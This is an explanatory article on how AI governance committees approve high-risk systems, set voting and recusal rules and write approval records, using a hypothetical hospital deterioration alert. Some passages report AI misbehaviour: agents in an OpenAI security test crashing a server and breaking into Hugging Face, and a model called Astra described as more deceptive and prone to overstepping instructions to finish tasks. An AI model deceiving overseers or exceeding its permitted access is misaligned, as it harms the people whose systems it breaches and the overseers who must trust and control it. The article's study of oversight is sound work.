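# How AI governance committees record approvals of high-risk systems and decide when to review them

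## What committees approve, and which rules require it

An AI governance committee is a group within an organisation that reviews proposed uses of artificial intelligence and either decides on them or advises the person who decides. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and AI companies use such committees mainly for high-risk systems, those whose errors or misuse could seriously harm people's health, safety, rights or livelihoods, or cause damage on a large scale. Approval is permission to deploy one version of a system for one purpose and in one setting. It means that someone with the authority to do so has accepted the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

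In a hypothetical hospital, managers want to switch on a vendor's alert for deteriorating patients. The software scores patients' records and warns ward staff when a score suggests that someone is getting worse. It would produce 200 alerts a month. In local testing its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was 0.30, so about 60 alerts a month would be correct and about 140 would be false alarms. A committee of seven has to decide whether to allow it. The committee needs more than the 0.30 to decide, because a well-staffed hospital may easily handle four to five false alarms a day that could overburden a short-staffed night shift, and positive predictive value doesn't count patients who deteriorated without an alert.

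The committee's approval covers only the version it examined, for a stated purpose, set of users, group of patients and setting. It also limits what the software may do. For example, the software might be allowed to message a nurse but not to order a blood test. The approval doesn't extend to the same version on a children's ward, or to next year's version on the approved ward. The committee documents this scope in an approval record, along with the evidence, the votes, any conditions and the date the approval expires.

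Committees might also give conditional approval, which holds only if the hospital meets stated requirements before launch or during use. A waiver, by contrast, is a recorded decision to let a system run without meeting a requirement that would otherwise apply. After approval, changes in patients, equipment and record-keeping can alter the data that reach the model or how those data relate to outcomes. Engineers call this drift, and it can make a system less accurate even if nobody changes the software. Committees therefore set a scheduled review when they approve a system, and name event triggers (a change, a measurement, an incident or an outside development) that require an earlier one. A review can lead to reconsideration, a formal new decision that may continue, change, restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval.

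### Clearances, test results and purchases

The hospital's vendor may provide a certificate, good test results and a contract ready to sign. None of these is a deployment approval, though people easily mistake them for one.

A clearance from a regulator, or from an outside body that checks products under safety law, applies to the product as its maker describes it. EU law calls the maker the provider, the party that develops a system or places it on the market, and the hospital the deployer, the party that uses it in its own work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, rely heavily on the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A certificate can show that the alert is fit for that use, but not whether this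 hospital has enough nurses at night to answer it. The Commission also notes that a deployer can become subject to the provider's obligations if it uses an ordinary system for a new purpose that makes the system high-risk.

Test results are evidence for the approval decision, which is a separate step. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) separates the two in M-25-21, its April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. Agencies must test a system before deployment. A reviewer who took no part in development then looks for gaps in the impact assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the individual accepting the risk, who signs. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US regulators in April 2026, gives a reason for this separation: material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. For OpenAI's most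 capable models, its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may draw out more once the model is in use.

Buying a system is another separate step, and the US government covers it in a separate memorandum. The law firm Hunton notes in *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* that agencies' contracts must let them regularly monitor and evaluate the systems they buy. A hospital that signs a contract without such a clause could reach its review date with no data to review. Vendors may also withhold code and training data, but the Federal Reserve still expects banks to validate the models they buy and keep monitoring them. OMB treats the acceptance of AI risk as separate from the security authorisation that every federal information system needs, so permission from the IT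 department is not enough.

### Where the line for "high-risk" falls

Under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, a system can become high-risk by way of a product or by way of a list. The product route catches AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires an outside conformity assessment. The list, in the act's Annex III, covers uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is a plain example. The list has exceptions, among them systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but a provider relying on one must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and a system that profiles individuals gets no exception at all. Nor can a vendor market a system for every kind of work and escape through a line in the terms of service. The European Commission regards such a disclaimer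 as insufficient where the rest of the sales material promotes high-risk uses. (The guidelines are a draft and would not bind anyone even when final; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority.)

US federal agencies use the term "high-impact" AI. OMB defines a use as high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. The EU looks first at what the provider intends the system to do, while OMB looks first at what the agency does with the output, so the same software could be covered by one definition and not the other. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact uses in spring 2026, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies.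 Not all were ready*.

In bank supervision, a model's "materiality" depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output. A model that estimates defaults across a large mortgage portfolio would rank high on both, while one that forecasts branch visitors probably would not. The Federal Reserve leaves each bank to grade the materiality of its own models and notes that similar models at two banks may carry different risks.

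Which rules apply to a hospital depends on who runs it and where it is. In a US federal hospital, the invented alert would be presumed high-impact because OMB's list of such uses includes patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. In the EU, it would most likely qualify as high-risk under the rules for regulated products, if it counts as a medical device and device law requires an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) stress that only a subset of regulated products qualifies. Neither definition covers a private US hospital, so its own policy has to specify which systems go before the committee, whatever other health law applies.

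Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, assess risks of far greater harm than the hospital's alert could cause, however badly it performed. OpenAI defines systemic risk as the foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. It sorts models into tiers by what they could help someone do. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI has in some cases treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it.

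The decision whether to label a system high-impact deserves a record, because the label makes testing, monitoring and sign-off mandatory. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had moved two general office assistants from high-impact to not high-impact around the time of its compliance deadline. The change may well have been right, since an office assistant's output is seldom the principal basis for a decision or action, but it also removed those requirements for both tools. For uses that OMB presumes are high-impact, an official who thinks the label doesn't fit must say so in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the judgment at any time.

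### What the rules require, and from when

The EU's core duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Once the duties apply, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor how the system runs, and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers will also have to suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Some will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights as well.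 The German engineering association VDE lists these as public institutions, private ones that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit checks or to price life and health cover. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, and by 2 September 2027 the Commission must give them guidance on how to plan this monitoring.

If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the EU market before the relevant date, further units of the same model are exempt from the new high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use an alert first sold in 2026 for years before the AI Act imposed any high-risk duty or forced a first review. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. That date appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so the safer reading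 is that new systems do not get the extension, although the law firm Cooley presents 2030 as the new deadline for public-sector systems in general.

Equivalent duties already apply to US federal agencies. They had until 3 April 2026 to put OMB's minimum practices in place for every high-impact use or safely stop using the AI. Those practices include periodic human review after launch and monitoring to detect changes in the system, its data or its context. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. That officer, but no one more junior, may also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must certify each waiver again every year. FedScoop found very few waivers in use. It also found agencies that seemed to have missed the deadline, and four high-impact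 uses that Veterans Affairs had retired or moved back to pre-deployment.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) replaced SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk for US banks, according to its cover letter. It is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, banks normally validate a model before first using it and monitor it afterwards, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if it limits the use or monitors it more closely. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, the systems a bank's committee now has most reason to worry about, so the bank must rely on its own governance for those.

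Frontier AI laboratories are subject to rules in both California and the EU. According to AESOP Academy (2026), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework each year on how they identify, mitigate and govern catastrophic risks. Elena Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that the act took effect around the start of 2026, and TensorFeed puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. In the EU, duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. OpenAI wrote its framework to address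 both sets of rules. If a model's residual risk is too high, the framework requires further safeguards before release. When OpenAI releases a model, it documents why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

### A name on the decision, with or without a vote

Hardly any of these rules require a committee to vote. OMB requires the larger agencies to convene AI governance boards to coordinate policy, but an individual signs to accept the risk of a particular system. That person should be at the lowest appropriate level and preferably accountable for the results of the programme the system serves. Article 26 of the EU AI Act expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for human oversight. The Federal Reserve wants banks to define responsibilities clearly, and holds that good validation depends more on the rigour of the review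 than on organisational structure. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that inform the written justification.

Research ethics is an exception. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve research on human subjects, and federal rules cover its votes, minutes and renewals. Committees for AI deployment have mostly copied this structure without a legal requirement behind it, so their votes have only the force that the organisation's own policy gives them. A committee is still useful because no single person at the invented hospital is likely to understand the model, the wards and the law equally well. But all seven members can vote for the alert while each believes that another member has accepted the 140 false alarms a month.

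## Choosing who votes, who decides and who can overrule

When seven committee members each rely on the others to weigh a risk, the committee's charter, which sets out its powers, is partly at fault. The charter has to specify which systems need a vote, who votes, how many objections stop a deployment, and whether anyone can overrule the result.

### Which systems need the full committee

A hospital may have dozens of AI tools in use or on order, too many for a committee of seven busy people to study, so many organisations match the approver to the risk. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department that automates all or part of an administrative decision answers a questionnaire about its system. The score puts the system on one of four levels, from brief and reversible effects (Level I) to irreversible ones (Level IV). In the directive as issued in 2019, Levels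 I and II need no special approval. Level III needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and Level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and trains its own models, likewise assigns approval by risk level. Engineers document the results for low-risk models, while riskier models need approval from a business unit leader or, at the highest risk level, an independent committee.

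Matching the approver to the risk level saves effort, but it gives considerable power to whoever assigns the level. A manager who wants a tool running quickly has a reason to call it minor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, covers every frontier model planned for release. It also covers AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use them. If it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, the reviewers in the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, make the final decision.

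Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has teams register algorithms that could affect patient care, so its oversight committee learns of a tool before anyone has decided how risky it is. The committee then reviews models before a silent trial, in which the model runs but clinicians don't see its output, again before a trial in live care, and again before general use. The invented hospital would learn from a silent trial how many alerts its night shift should expect, before any nurse had to answer one.

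Institutional review boards have an expedited process for some minimal-risk studies. One experienced member can approve such a study alone, but only the full board can reject it. A hospital could use the same rule for low-risk software and let the lone reviewer send anything doubtful to the committee.

### Members, quorum and recusal

The federal rules for review boards are also the most developed model for how to run the meeting. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can act only when more than half its members are present, including a non-scientist, and approval requires a majority of those present. A seven-member board can therefore meet with four members present, and three of those four can approve.

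The invented hospital might want a stricter rule. Suppose its seven members are an intensive-care doctor, a night nurse, a data scientist, a patient-safety officer, a lawyer, a security specialist and a patient representative. A quorum defined only by number would let four of them approve the alert with nobody present who knows how four or five false alarms a day affect a short-staffed ward. The charter can prevent this by naming roles that must be present, with a deputy for each so that one absence doesn't stop the committee from making decisions.

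Recusal removes members from decisions in which they have a stake. On a review board, a member with a conflicting interest may answer the board's questions but may not otherwise take part, and doesn't count towards the quorum. In the hospital, recusing the data scientist would be awkward because they ran the local test and probably know more about the alert than anyone else on the committee. They can present the 0.30 result and explain how it was measured, then leave before the other six vote.

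OpenAI's published rules for its advisory group are much less detailed. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI specifies no quorum, voting threshold or recusal rule for the group. The chair could therefore put forward a view that most members reject, and a member who hopes for another term depends for reappointment on the person whose launch is under review. Many company committees work this way, and it doesn't show that members go easy on a launch, but their independence depends more on their character than on rules.

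Conflicts of interest can also arise at board level. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, noted in September that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. Two newly appointed directors ran businesses that were significant OpenAI customers. That month the foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and he has only a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That recusal protects the government's work from his tie to OpenAI but does not limit what he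 may decide at OpenAI.

A hospital could borrow its definition of a conflict of interest from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, although that definition applies to outside reviewers and not to the company's own decision-makers. The policy bars a reviewing organisation from holding a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review, and their superiors, also cannot have a financial interest in the company or a family member, partner or housemate there. A hospital would want to count research funding and consulting fees from the vendor as conflicts too.

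### How many objections should stop a deployment

Suppose the alert rarely fires for patients whose vital signs the ward still records on paper. Each of the seven members judges the proposal alone and has a 0.3 chance of spotting this flaw. If a proposal is sound, each member has a 0.05 chance of wrongly reporting a flaw.

The chance that nobody spots the flaw is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so a committee that lets any single member block would catch it 92% of the time. The chance that exactly one member spots it is 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or about 0.25. A committee that requires two objectors misses those cases too, and catches the flaw 67% of the time. The chance of at least *k* objectors is the sum of C(7, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)⁷⁻ʲ for *j* from *k* to 7, where *p* is 0.3 for a flawed proposal and 0.05 for a sound one.

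| Objections needed to block | Approvals needed to pass | Flawed proposal blocked | Sound proposal blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 92% | 30% |
| 2 | 6 | 67% | 4% |
| 3 | 5 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 13% | 0.02% |

The last row is the majority vote, which many committees would adopt by default. It almost never blocks a sound proposal, but it lets through seven in eight flawed ones, because four members will rarely all notice a defect that each has only a 30% chance of noticing. Majority voting works well when most members are more likely than not to be right, but it is a poor way to find a defect that most of them will miss.

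The best rule depends on how common flaws are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 20 of 100 proposals are flawed, a committee that needs two objections to block a proposal stops about 13 of the flawed ones and wrongly holds up three or four of the 80 sound ones. With a single veto, it stops about 18 and wrongly holds up 24. The veto therefore adds about four wrongful blocks for each extra flaw it catches, so it is worth having only if a flawed deployment does more than about four times as much harm as a wrongful block. That is easy to believe of a system that could do irreversible harm. It is less clear for the hospital alert, because the ward misses about 60 correct warnings for every month of delay.

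Poor attendance weakens the committee. If only four members attend and the rule still requires two objections, the chance of catching the flaw falls from 67% to 35%.

The example also treats all members as equally likely to see every flaw, which they aren't. If the night nurse would notice a staffing problem nine times in ten, and raises false alarms no more often than anyone else, the charter could let only the nurse block proposals over staffing. That would catch 90% of staffing flaws and wrongly block 5% of sound proposals, compared with about 99% and 30% if any of the seven members could veto. It is hard, though, to decide in advance which member's subject a problem belongs to.

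A bigger weakness is the assumption that members judge independently. All seven probably read the same summary, and the vendor may have written much of it. Suppose that in half of all cases the summary omits the evidence of the flaw, so nobody can see it, and in the other half each member spots it with probability 0.6. Each member's average is still 0.3, but the committee now catches the flaw only 50% of the time if one member can block approval, 49% if it takes two, and 36% if it takes four. The voting rule matters less because members tend to see or miss the flaw together, and adding members could not raise the figure above 50%. Giving members different evidence would help more than adding votes. For instance, one member could read the raw test data, and another could spend a night on the ward during a silent trial.

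Deference to the chair does similar damage. If the chair speaks first and the other six members always go along, the seven votes reflect only one person's judgment. The committee then catches the flaw 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time under every rule in the table. Even if only three members follow the chair, the chance of catching the flaw under a single-veto rule drops from 92% to 76%.

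One remedy is for members to write down their judgments before they talk, and for the chair to speak last. Discussion still helps, because a member who has found the flaw can show it to the other six, and a majority rule may then do far better than 13%. A committee gets some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion if it takes a written vote, discusses the objections, votes again and records both counts.

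### Whether the vote binds, and who can overrule it

At OpenAI, the advisory group assesses a model and its safeguards and recommends what to do, but leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without the group taking part, so the group cannot "filibuster". This stops a few members from delaying a launch by never finishing their review, but it also allows a launch without the group's recommendation. The board's safety committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

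The group has an even weaker formal role in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, where its recommendations inform the written justification for a release only "as available and appropriate". OpenAI refers readers to its voluntary Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. OpenAI gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes.

These arrangements may change soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra seemed to be nearing a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was still working on a framework to codify its new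 training practices. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was still in effect in September.

OpenAI's safety committee has gained more power to overrule the company's leadership since 2024. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that the CEO had left the committee and that it could now delay launches, where before it could only make recommendations. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 confirmed that it can halt a release. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the company's restructuring, described this power as real but questioned whether the committee was willing to use it. Kolter has since testified in court that the committee formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data held up other models, and that it met no pushback. The committee therefore does use its power, but outsiders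 can't tell how hard those two cases were without knowing the dates or reasons. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, which is made up of part-time directors, has dedicated staff. Without such staff, it depends largely on the company to tell it what might need overruling.

A rule written in advance can also constrain the person who decides. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have such ability. It kept many Astra workloads on hold but let some training and testing continue under its strictest security controls. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these safeguards, although it had promised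 to update the framework before any model reached that level. Such rules are worth having, but they constrain the decision-maker less if that person also decides when they apply and what satisfies them.

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, normally decide without a committee vote. The company's experts first draft a Risk Report covering its models, and colleagues criticise the draft. The CEO and the officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its directors. Passing on the criticism is a good feature because directors who see only a finished report have little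 basis for questioning it.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report if a "major role" in the case for going ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. Every developer in a race can make this argument, so there is good reason not to leave the decision to executives of a competing company. But whether the argument played a major role is a judgment call, and Anthropic's policy gives judgment calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose power the rule limits. The Trust has another check that doesn't depend on that judgment. Since April, it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, as Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes.

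Review boards have a stronger arrangement than either company. Officials at a university or hospital may stop research that its review board has approved, but they may not approve research that the board has rejected. If the invented hospital copied this rule and let two objections block approval, a vote of five to two would keep the alert off. The chief medical officer could not switch it on, and the alert's supporters would have to return with better evidence or a smaller proposal. But two stubborn members could keep out a useful system indefinitely. Allowing an appeal to the hospital's board, with written reasons from both sides, would address that without giving the override to the manager who wants the system.

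### One signature or seven

Some organisations would rather have a named person sign than hold a vote. They argue that nobody is responsible for a group's decision, and the argument has some merit. If seven members approve the alert unanimously under majority rule, each can truthfully say that changing their own vote would have made no difference, which a person who signs alone cannot say. Canada's deputy heads and the officials who accept AI risk in US agencies are responsible by virtue of their office, so an investigator knows whom to ask.

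The argument against a single signatory is that one person is easier to pressure than a committee. If three members oppose a deployment and two objections are enough to block it, its supporters have to change two minds. With a single signatory they have to change only one, and that person may have a bonus or a promotion at stake. At OpenAI the CEO makes the final decision, and the CEO has the most reason to feel commercial pressure and the most power to pass it on. A committee is harder to pressure only if its members don't all owe their seats to the same person.

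In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Jackson (2026), citing the company's head of safety systems, writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task. The decision counts against the more cynical version of the reply above, because it shows that a company whose CEO makes the final decision can turn down its own product. But this is one case, and nothing published suggests that the CEO and the safety staff disagreed about it, which is when the structure would matter. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it, and requiring more signatures inside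 the company would not answer that objection.

The two arguments are compatible for most organisations, because the committee can have the power to block a system while a named person has the duty to accept any remaining risk. The alert would then need a committee vote without a block and the chief medical officer's signature under a sentence that mentions the 140 false alarms a month. The officer might still use the vote to avoid responsibility, but that is harder when the false alarm figure appears above the signature.

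Anthropic's use of two signatories is a smaller step in the same direction, though its procedures don't cover disagreements between them. Staff who think someone has broken the policy can report it anonymously. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

### Emergencies

The charter also has to specify who may act when the committee cannot meet, such as in the middle of the night. It needs different rules for stopping a system and for starting one.

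OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why it should be easy to stop a test. According to Not For Private Gain, responders at the company linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of its security tests on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. On 21 July it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Staff could have stopped the test at several points, but the default was to continue.

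OpenAI has since changed that default. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity without waiting for an executive. For slower emergencies, the advisory group has a fast track, and its chair coordinates the immediate response with leadership.

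Starting a system in an emergency is riskier, because urgency is the usual excuse for skipping a review. US drug and device rules let a doctor use an experimental treatment on a patient in a life-threatening emergency without the review board's prior approval. The doctor must report the use to the board within five working days, and the board must review any further use at that institution. A hospital could treat AI the same way by letting one named official authorise a single use for a few days.

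In the hypothetical hospital, the nurse in charge of a shift could turn the alert off at any hour, but only the committee could turn it back on. While it was off, the ward would lose about two correct warnings a day. The charter should therefore require a fallback during that time, such as more frequent checks by hand, and make sure the night shift has enough staff to do them.

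## Writing the approval record

Suppose a night nurse turns off an AI system's alert, and a few weeks later the committee has to decide whether to turn it back on. By then the system's data scientist may have left, and the ward may have a manager who has never met the committee. The committee will have to work from the approval record, a page or two that states what it approved and why, with the test reports and vendor documents filed behind it. A field belongs in the record if leaving it out would make this decision harder.

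### System, scope and evidence

To identify the system, the record needs the product name, the vendor's version, the score at which the alert warns the nurse, and the data it receives. The last three affect how often the alert fires. If someone lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.60, the ward gets more alerts from the same version. Without these details, nobody can establish later whether the ward is still using what the committee approved. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026), a proposed framework for hospitals that use AI to interpret heart data, advises them to keep their own record of the deployed version. A hospital that leaves this to the vendor may learn of an update only when nurses notice more alerts.

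The approved scope should also state what the committee ruled out. If the record describes the patients only as "inpatients", a manager can extend the alert to another ward, believing that the committee allowed it. The accuracy figures may not hold there. Ngwu warns that a threshold developed in a specialist hospital may produce too many false alarms in primary care, where fewer patients have the condition. Wards also differ in how often patients deteriorate. On a ward where patients deteriorate half as often, the alert's positive predictive value would fall from 0.30 to about 0.18 even if its sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, because correct alerts would halve while false ones stayed about the same.

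For each piece of evidence, the record should give the date, the version tested, the number of cases and what counted as success. If the 0.30 comes from a two-month silent trial in which 120 of 400 alerts were correct, the 95% margin of error is about 0.045 either way. If it came from 12 of 40 alerts, the margin would be about 0.14, and a figure of 0.22 the following summer might be due to chance alone. The definition of a correct alert matters as much. If the trial counted patients who needed urgent treatment within 24 hours, and a later audit counts only transfers to intensive care, the alert will seem to have got worse when only the definition has changed.

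The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, contains a safeguard against this kind of confusion. AI companies that sign it must report at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results for themselves. A hospital could attach five randomly chosen alerts, with the patients' identities removed.

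Known gaps need their own field, because if the record lists only the tests that the hospital ran, a later reader will probably assume that they covered everything important. In this case the trial didn't count patients who deteriorated without an alert, and the alert rarely fires for patients whose vital signs the ward records on paper. Once a gap is recorded, the committee can assign someone to close it by a set date. After an accident, the field also shows whether the committee knew about a weakness or missed it, which matters because a known weakness and a missed one call for different remedies.

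The record should state the residual risk as a number, next to the name of the person who accepted it. A reviewer can compare an estimate such as "about 140 false alarms a month" on a hospital ward with the actual count, but can't do that with a rating of "low".

### Votes, recusals and disagreements

The most exact legal model for recording a vote is the US rule on review board minutes, 45 CFR 46.115. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2020), the minutes must show:

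- who attended;
- what the board did;
- how many members voted for, voted against and abstained;
- the basis for requiring changes to a study or disapproving it;
- a summary of the disputed issues and how the board resolved them.

Boards often fall short of this. OHRP and FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), non-binding guidance from the two US agencies that oversee the boards, lists faults the agencies have cited boards for. Some boards had no minutes. Others left it unclear what they had approved, or recorded a vote only as "passed unanimously", which doesn't show how many people voted. On the hospital's committee, it could mean seven members or only four, who are much less likely to catch a flaw.

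Recusals and abstentions need separate entries, because an abstaining member counts towards the quorum and a recused member doesn't. If four members of a seven-member board attend and one is recused for a conflict of interest, only three count, so the board has no quorum and can't vote. Minutes that recorded three votes for and one abstention would make an invalid approval look valid. OHRP and FDA also want the minutes to identify the recused member, the reason, and any deputy who took the seat. In the hospital, a deputy could vote in place of the data scientist who ran the trial.

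When a committee requires a change, it should record the reason with the requirement. AAHRPP's *Documenting Discussions and Decisions on Research Studies and Activities*, a tip sheet from a body that accredits research ethics programmes, gives a model sentence in which a board prefers a $10 gift certificate for a toy as payment because it would not unduly influence anyone. A later board that wants to raise the payment then knows to consider whether the larger amount would do so. If the hospital's committee requires four nurses on every night shift and doesn't record why, its successors can't tell whether a more accurate version of the alert would make the fourth nurse unnecessary.

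AAHRPP also advises boards to summarise a dispute even if they accept the proposal unchanged. Such disputes are the easiest to lose because no condition of approval reflects them. A committee that approves several tools in one meeting faces a similar problem. The accreditor's checklist, *Element II.5*, calls for minutes that record a separate deliberation for each action.

The federal rule doesn't require votes to be recorded by name. Names would let a hospital see, over several years, whose objections turned out to be right, but they might also make a junior member less willing to object to a chief's project. One compromise is to publish the count and let dissenters choose whether to sign their objections. This gives limited protection in a committee of seven, because everyone will guess who wrote an unsigned objection about, for example, night staffing.

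Some decisions happen outside the meeting. When a review board's chair suspends a study for safety reasons, OHRP and FDA want the chair to report the suspension to the full board and the minutes to summarise the discussion. The hospital could likewise tell the committee whenever a nurse turns off the alert at night, and summarise the discussion in the minutes. Otherwise the committee might renew the approval without knowing that the ward had switched the alert off six times.

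### The reasons for approval, and what would undo them

The rule on minutes requires a board to record its reasons when it refuses or changes a study, but not when it approves one. This is a gap for AI systems, because later reviewers have to establish whether the reasons for approval still hold, and they can't do that if nobody recorded them.

The EU code requires these reasons. Under its Measure 7.2, a company must give a detailed justification for why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the conditions it can reasonably foresee in which that justification "would no longer hold". In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI commits to documenting both in almost the same words. OpenAI describes the framework as its public summary of how it meets the code, so the idea very probably comes from the code.

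Under the code, a listed condition coming true is a ground for updating the report, and the company must give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it. OpenAI's examples of grounds for an update are changed capabilities, riskier uses and serious incidents. A listed condition coming true isn't among them, but OpenAI's general rule, to update when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, would cover it. Outsiders can't easily check how this works in practice, because the code doesn't require the published summary to include the conditions. The AI Office sees the full report, except for anything that national security law requires a company to redact.

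The most useful field for later reviewers at the hospital is probably the one for what would make the approval unsound. The alert helps patients only because a rapid-response team comes when a nurse calls. If the hospital ended the team's night cover, the main reason for approving the alert at night would be gone, but accuracy measurements would not prompt a review because the alert would be as accurate as before. If the record lists night cover among the things the approval depends on, anyone who hears about the cut can see that the committee needs to meet.

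Someone who wasn't at the meeting should be able to check each item on the list, such as whether the rapid-response team still covers nights. "If performance deteriorates" is too vague to check, and "if the alert proves unsafe" is circular. The people who want the system have a reason to keep the list short and vague, so the committee could ask a member who voted against it to write the first draft. No list will be complete. Under the code, a company need only include what it can reasonably foresee, and near misses and evidence that the original tests were misleading are separate grounds for an update.

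### Conditions, dates and the person responsible

The remaining fields record what the ward should do with the approval. Staff can't follow a condition that wasn't written down. Without an expiry date, an approval continues until somebody objects, so OHRP and FDA recommend recording both the date it takes effect and the period it covers. If the record doesn't list events that trigger an earlier review, the committee may not discuss an incident in the second month until the review in the twelfth.

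All of this depends on someone monitoring the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, observes that organisations often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It argues that real evidence is a named reviewer, the authority to decide, the event that requires action and the route for escalating a problem. The person responsible for the alert is usually not the one who accepted the risk. For example, a chief medical officer who accepts 140 false alarms a month won't be on the ward to count them. The record should give the post as well as the name, because otherwise the duty lapses when the person changes jobs.

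### How long to keep it

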